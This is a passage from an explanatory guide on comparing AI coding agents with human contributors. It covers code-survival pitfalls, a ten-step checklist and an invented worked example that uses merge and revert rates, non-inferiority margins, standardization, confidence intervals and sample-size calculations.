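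An early modification can be a planned next step rather than a repair. Devin typically modified its own code 2.8 days after the merge, compared with 42 days for Copilot. The researchers read 20 of these Devin commits and found that 14 continued the original task or moved on to the next in a series. Counting every quick edit as rework would make Devin look less reliable even if its user had divided a large job into several pull requests.

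### Steps for a fair comparison

*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* ends with a checklist of ten recommendations. In the order that a researcher would need them, they become these steps:

1. Choose repositories with merged pull requests by both agents and people. Decide how long to follow the code, and report which pull requests that rule excludes.
2. Remove third-party and generated files, but keep every other added line. Following at most 20 files per pull request and 100 lines per file moved Devin's ratio from 0.90 to 1.29.
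3. Follow each line through moves and renames, and confirm every modification in its diff. Git's blame command can do the tracking if run in reverse with move and copy detection. In a hand check, about 99% of the modifications found this way were real, compared with 36% of those found by watching line numbers.
4. Separate changes to the code's structure from new names, values and formatting. Nearly a fifth of the edits to lines changed only spaces or similar characters.
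5. Calculate the results with each line counting once and with each pull request counting once. Report how many of the lines came from the largest pull requests.
6. Compare agents with people within repositories and cluster the errors by repository. State the smallest difference that the study could have detected.
7. Check whether the hazard ratio changes over time. If it does, give separate ratios for the first month, the next two months and the period after that.
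8. Classify the reasons for modifications with several language models, and check a sample by hand. When three models agreed, their label matched the researcher's 86% of the time. When only two agreed, theirs matched 54% of the time, so a person should read those commits.
9. Record who made each modification, and say whether a commit by a person with an agent as co-author counts as the agent's.
10. Repeat the analysis with other reasonable choices and publish all the results.

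The fifth step matters most when a few pull requests are very large. Rahman and colleagues give the example of a project with 100 human pull requests. One adds 10,000 lines, which someone reformats a week later, and the other 99 add ten lines each, which nobody changes. In total, 91% of the human lines have changed but only 1% of the human pull requests have, so the line figure doesn't describe what happened to a typical contribution.

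### What it means for a line to survive

A line of code may last because it is right, because nothing uses it, or because nobody understands it well enough to risk changing it. All three look the same in a survival curve. Codex's change to wavesurfer.js, which repeated the calculation it was meant to avoid, would count as surviving until someone noticed the fault.

How soon code is changed also depends on which file it is in. In one analysis of the 215 repositories, lines in test files changed at about 59% of the rate of other lines, and lines in files that the pull request had created changed at about 57%. Supervised agents had more of both kinds of line. Adjusting for these differences and for the file's age and recent activity moved their hazard ratio within repositories only slightly, from 0.81 to 0.84, so these factors don't explain why those agents' code lasted longer. But such adjustments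 can't account for whether anyone depends on a file.

A line can be modified even if nothing was wrong with it. If one agent works on the busiest part of a program and another adds rarely used options, the first agent's lines will change sooner, even if its code is better.

A maintainer can examine a sample of surviving agent and human changes. They can search for the places that call the code, or log whether it runs in normal use, to see whether anything depends on it. Open bug reports may describe faults in the code. To find out whether people understand the code, the maintainer can ask a developer who didn't write it to make a small change, and see how long it takes and whether anything else breaks.

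## A worked assessment of one agent in one project

The project, the agent and all the figures in this example are invented. The maintainers of a web library have been assigning issues to a coding agent for six months, and they want to know whether to keep giving it the same kind of work. They can compare its pull requests with those of their regular contributors, and they know which merged changes they later reverted.

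### Decisions to make before looking at the results

Someone who has already seen the results can easily choose the baseline or outcome that gives the expected answer, even without meaning to. The maintainers therefore write down these decisions before they count any merges:

| Decision | Choice |
|---|---|
| Question | Does the project merge the agent's work about as often as people's, on the tasks the agent gets now? |
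| Agent | Version 3.1, with the project's current instruction file |
| Baseline | Pull requests by regular contributors in the same months, with no agent trace |
| Main outcome | A merge within 30 days, after approval by someone who neither wrote the change nor ran the agent |
| Second outcome | A revert within 90 days of the merge, confirmed by hand |
| Task size | Small or large, judged from the issue before anyone starts work |
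| Acceptable shortfall | 5 percentage points |

The approval rule matters because letting people merge their own work can by itself create a gap between human and agent pull requests, as it did in the airbyte data from *Merged, Not Measured*. Judging a task's size from the issue keeps a small task from being counted as large because its solution is wordy.

### Choosing the acceptable shortfall

Medical researchers face a similar problem when a new drug has fewer side effects than the usual one and they need to know whether it works nearly as well. They run a *non-inferiority trial*, which tests whether the new drug is worse by more than a fixed amount, called the *margin*. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on the choice of the non-inferiority margin* (2005) bases the margin on how much loss of effectiveness would matter to patients. A small study doesn't justify a wider margin, because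 the harm from a given loss doesn't depend on how many patients are in the study.

The agency's draft replacement, the *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), strongly discourages setting or changing the margin after the trial, because it is hard to prove that the results didn't influence the choice. If no affordable trial could rule out an important loss, researchers should say so instead of choosing a margin their trial can meet.

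The maintainers' main loss is the time they spend reviewing changes that they don't merge. They expect about 200 agent pull requests every six months, so each percentage point of shortfall means two more wasted reviews. At half an hour per review, a 5-point shortfall would waste five hours of their time, which is the most they are willing to lose. A project with fewer reviewers might set its limit at 2 points.

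The maintainers can check their choice of margin by imagining a result that shows the agent to be between 1 and 4 points worse than people. With a margin of 5 points, the agent would pass. If they would be unhappy with that outcome, the margin is too wide.

Barrak and colleagues also used a margin of 5 points in their study of infrastructure code, but they chose their criteria after examining the results and describe them as exploratory. They called agents' acceptance "comparable" for a type of change if the 95% confidence interval ruled out a deficit of more than 5 points. For changes by silent agents that removed infrastructure, the interval ran from −5.2 to 0.5 points, so the result was inconclusive. A margin of only 6 points would have made it comparable, though there is no sign that they chose 5 points to get a particular result.

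### Comparing the merge rates

After six months, the maintainers count the merges:

| Tasks | Agent | Human | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 135 of 150 (90%) | 152 of 160 (95%) | −5 points |
| Large | 25 of 50 (50%) | 156 of 240 (65%) | −15 points |
| All | 160 of 200 (80%) | 308 of 400 (77%) | +3 points |

The agent leads overall but trails on both kinds of task, because 75% of its tasks were small, compared with 40% of people's.

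For a fair total, the maintainers have to apply the same mix of tasks to both groups. Epidemiologists call this *standardization*. As *Rothman diagrams* explains, it means multiplying the rate in each category by that category's share of a chosen mix, then adding the results. The maintainers asked about the tasks the agent gets now, so they use its own mix:

- agent: 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 50% = 80%
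- human: 0.75 × 95% + 0.25 × 65% = 87.5%
- difference: 80% − 87.5% = −7.5 points

At the human rates, the project would have merged about 175 of the agent's 200 pull requests, 15 more than it did.

Chance could account for some of this gap. To find out how much, the maintainers calculate a standard error, which measures how far an estimate typically falls from the true value. For a merge rate *p* based on *n* pull requests, the square of the standard error, called the *variance*, is *p*(1 − *p*) / *n*. The variance of a difference between two separate groups is the sum of their variances, as Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains for tests of language models. When combining the small and large tasks, the maintainers square the weights:

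- small tasks: 0.90 × 0.10 / 150 + 0.95 × 0.05 / 160 = 0.000897
- large tasks: 0.50 × 0.50 / 50 + 0.65 × 0.35 / 240 = 0.005948
- combined: 0.75² × 0.000897 + 0.25² × 0.005948 = 0.000876
- standard error: √0.000876 = 0.0296, or 2.96 points
- 95% interval: −7.5 ± 1.96 × 2.96 = −13.3 to −1.7 points

If the maintainers could repeat the six months many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true difference.

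### Reading the interval against the margin

The whole interval is below zero, so the project seems to merge the agent's work less often than people's. An interval entirely above −5 would show that the shortfall is acceptable, and one entirely below −5 would show that it is too large. This interval includes −5, so the data can't settle which is true.

The answer would have been different if the maintainers had used the simple totals:

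| Comparison | Difference | 95% interval | Shortfall within 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple totals | +3.0 | −3.9 to 9.9 | Yes |
| Small tasks only | −5.0 | −10.9 to 0.9 | Unsettled |
| Large tasks only | −15.0 | −30.1 to 0.1 | Unsettled |
| Both, in the agent's mix | −7.5 | −13.3 to −1.7 | Unsettled |
| Both, in people's mix | −11.0 | −20.4 to −1.6 | Unsettled |

The agent would have passed on the simple totals only because it had easier tasks. The last row is an estimate of how the agent might do if it took over the contributors' work. Its interval is wide because large tasks make up 60% of that work, and the agent has attempted only 50 large tasks.

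The agent's acceptance would count as "lower" under Barrak and colleagues' criteria, because the interval excludes zero and the estimated deficit is at least 5 points. That is a reasonable description of the estimate, but the true deficit could still be as small as 2 points.

More data could settle the question. If the estimate stayed at −7.5, the interval would have to shrink from 5.8 points on each side to less than 2.5 to exclude −5. Its width is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so the maintainers would need about 5.4 times as much data (5.8 / 2.5, squared), or roughly 1,080 agent pull requests and 2,150 human ones.

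Careless data collection can also make it easier for the agent to pass. In its draft, the European Medicines Agency warns that flaws in a trial can make two treatments look more alike than they are, which raises the risk of wrongly accepting the new one. Counting unmarked agent pull requests as human often has the same effect. The maintainers should check their labels especially carefully before concluding that the shortfall is acceptable.

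### Comparing the reverts

The maintainers reverted 10 of the agent's 160 merged changes (6.3%) and 15 of people's 308 (4.9%). The difference is 1.4 points, and its standard error is:

√(0.0625 × 0.9375 / 160 + 0.0487 × 0.9513 / 308) = 0.0227, or 2.27 points

The 95% interval is therefore about −3.1 to 5.8 points. The agent's revert rate could be well below the human rate or more than twice it, so this result doesn't show which is higher.

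This simple interval, called a *Wald interval*, is also unreliable when events are rare. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, tested several methods on simulated data and found that Wald intervals missed the true value too often, especially in small samples with rates close to 0 or 100%. The *Wilson interval* is one of the better alternatives. For the agent's revert rate, it is 3.4% to 11.1%, compared with 2.5% to 10.0% for the Wald interval. Combining the Wilson intervals for both groups gives a difference of −2.7 to 6.6 points, which leads to the same conclusion.

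The mix of tasks may also make the gap look smaller than it is. Large tasks make up 16% of the agent's merged changes but 51% of people's. If the project reverts large changes more often, the gap on similar tasks is wider than 1.4 points. The agent has only ten reverts, so revert rates split by task size would be very uncertain.

### How many merged changes the comparison needs

Suppose that the maintainers want to know whether the agent doubles the revert rate from 5% to 10%. They choose a *power* of 80%, meaning that if the rate really does double, they have an 80% chance of detecting a difference. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, give a formula for the number needed in each group:

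*n* = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.075 × 0.925) + 0.84 × √(0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90)]² / 0.05²

*n* = (0.7301 + 0.3115)² / 0.0025 = 434

The 0.075 is the average of the two revert rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power to 80%. *Outcome measurements in orthopedic* (Bhandari, Petrisor and Schemitsch, 2007) gives 433 for the same two rates in an example about repeat ankle surgery.

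The maintainers therefore need about 430 merged changes per group, but the agent has only 160. At its current pace, it would take about 16 months to reach 430. With the current group sizes, the maintainers have only about a 53% chance of detecting a doubling. Detecting a smaller increase, from 5% to 7.5%, would take about 1,470 merged changes per group.

Hickey and colleagues recommend doing this calculation before collecting data. It would have shown the maintainers that six months of reverts were unlikely to be enough. They could then have planned to also inspect a sample of merged changes by hand, or to combine their data with data from similar projects.

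### When the same people submit many changes

All these intervals assume that each pull request is separate evidence. But if one developer always writes clear instructions for the agent and another never does, we learn less about the agent from 20 pull requests from each than from 40 from different people.

Anglin describes a correction called the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + *ρ* × (*B* − 1)

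Here *B* is the average number of pull requests per person, and *ρ* is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between people. The width of the interval is multiplied by the square root of the design effect.

Suppose that ten developers each used the agent for 20 pull requests, and 20 people each wrote 20 themselves. The interval for the difference in merge rates then depends on *ρ*:

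| *ρ* | Design effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | −13.3 to −1.7 |
| 0.01 | 1.19 | −13.8 to −1.2 |
| 0.05 | 1.95 | −15.6 to 0.6 |

If just 5% of the variation comes from differences between people, the interval includes zero, and the maintainers can no longer be confident that the agent trails. They would also need nearly twice as many merged changes to compare reverts, about 850 per group if each person contributed 20.

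Because only ten developers use the agent, Anglin's method replaces the multiplier of 1.96 with 2.26 when calculating an interval for the agent's own merge rate, which makes the interval another 15% wider.

The correction can be large. Miller found that allowing for related questions tripled the standard error in one test of language models. The correction for clustering by repository was even larger for Devin's code in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*. Miller recommends reporting the number of clusters next to the number of observations, so the maintainers should say that their 200 agent pull requests came from ten developers.

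### When the agent changes

The agent's count starts over with each new model version, because the old results describe a different system. If the project had merged 70 of 100 pull requests from version 3.0 and 90 of 100 from version 3.1, the combined rate of 80% would be too high for the old version and too low for the new one.

Real merge rates can change this much. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* reports that Devin's rose from about 60% to about 80% over 32 weeks. It rose even though new features, which projects merged less often than most other kinds of change, grew by 9.8 percentage points as a share of Devin's work. The study could not establish whether model updates, more experienced users or something else caused the rise.

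The maintainers should also start a new count after a major change to the agent's tools or instructions. They can keep adding to the human count as long as the contributors and review rules stay much the same, but they should still compare the new version with human pull requests from the same months. The old agent results can still be used for planning, as a rough guide to the rates to expect. If a new version arrives every few months, the agent may never reach 430 merged changes on any one version.

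### Writing the verdict

The maintainers could report their findings like this:

> Between January and June 2026, ten developers used version 3.1 of the agent on issues in this project, and we merged 160 of its 200 pull requests (80%). Three-quarters of the tasks were small. We merged 87.5% of our regular contributors' pull requests for the same mix of tasks, under the same approval rule. The agent's rate was 7.5 percentage points lower, with a 95% interval of 1.7 to 13.3 points. The interval would be wider, and might include zero, if results depend heavily on who submits the work. We can't tell whether the shortfall is more than the 5 points we had agreed to accept. We reverted 10 of the agent's 160 merged changes and 15 of our contributors' 308, too few reverts to compare the two rates. These results may not apply to later versions, other kinds of task or other projects.

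The maintainers can therefore keep using the agent while they collect more data. They might give it only small tasks for now, since half of its large pull requests were not merged.

The same data could easily lead to claims that go too far:

- **"The agent does better than our contributors, by 80% to 77%."** The agent had easier tasks, and the project merged its work less often on small and large tasks alike.
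- **"The agent's code is as reliable as human code, because the revert rates don't differ significantly."** The comparison was too small to rule out a revert rate twice as high as people's. Reverts also miss many faults.
- **"AI agents fall short of our standard by more than 5 points."** The interval includes smaller shortfalls, and the maintainers tested only one version of one agent.
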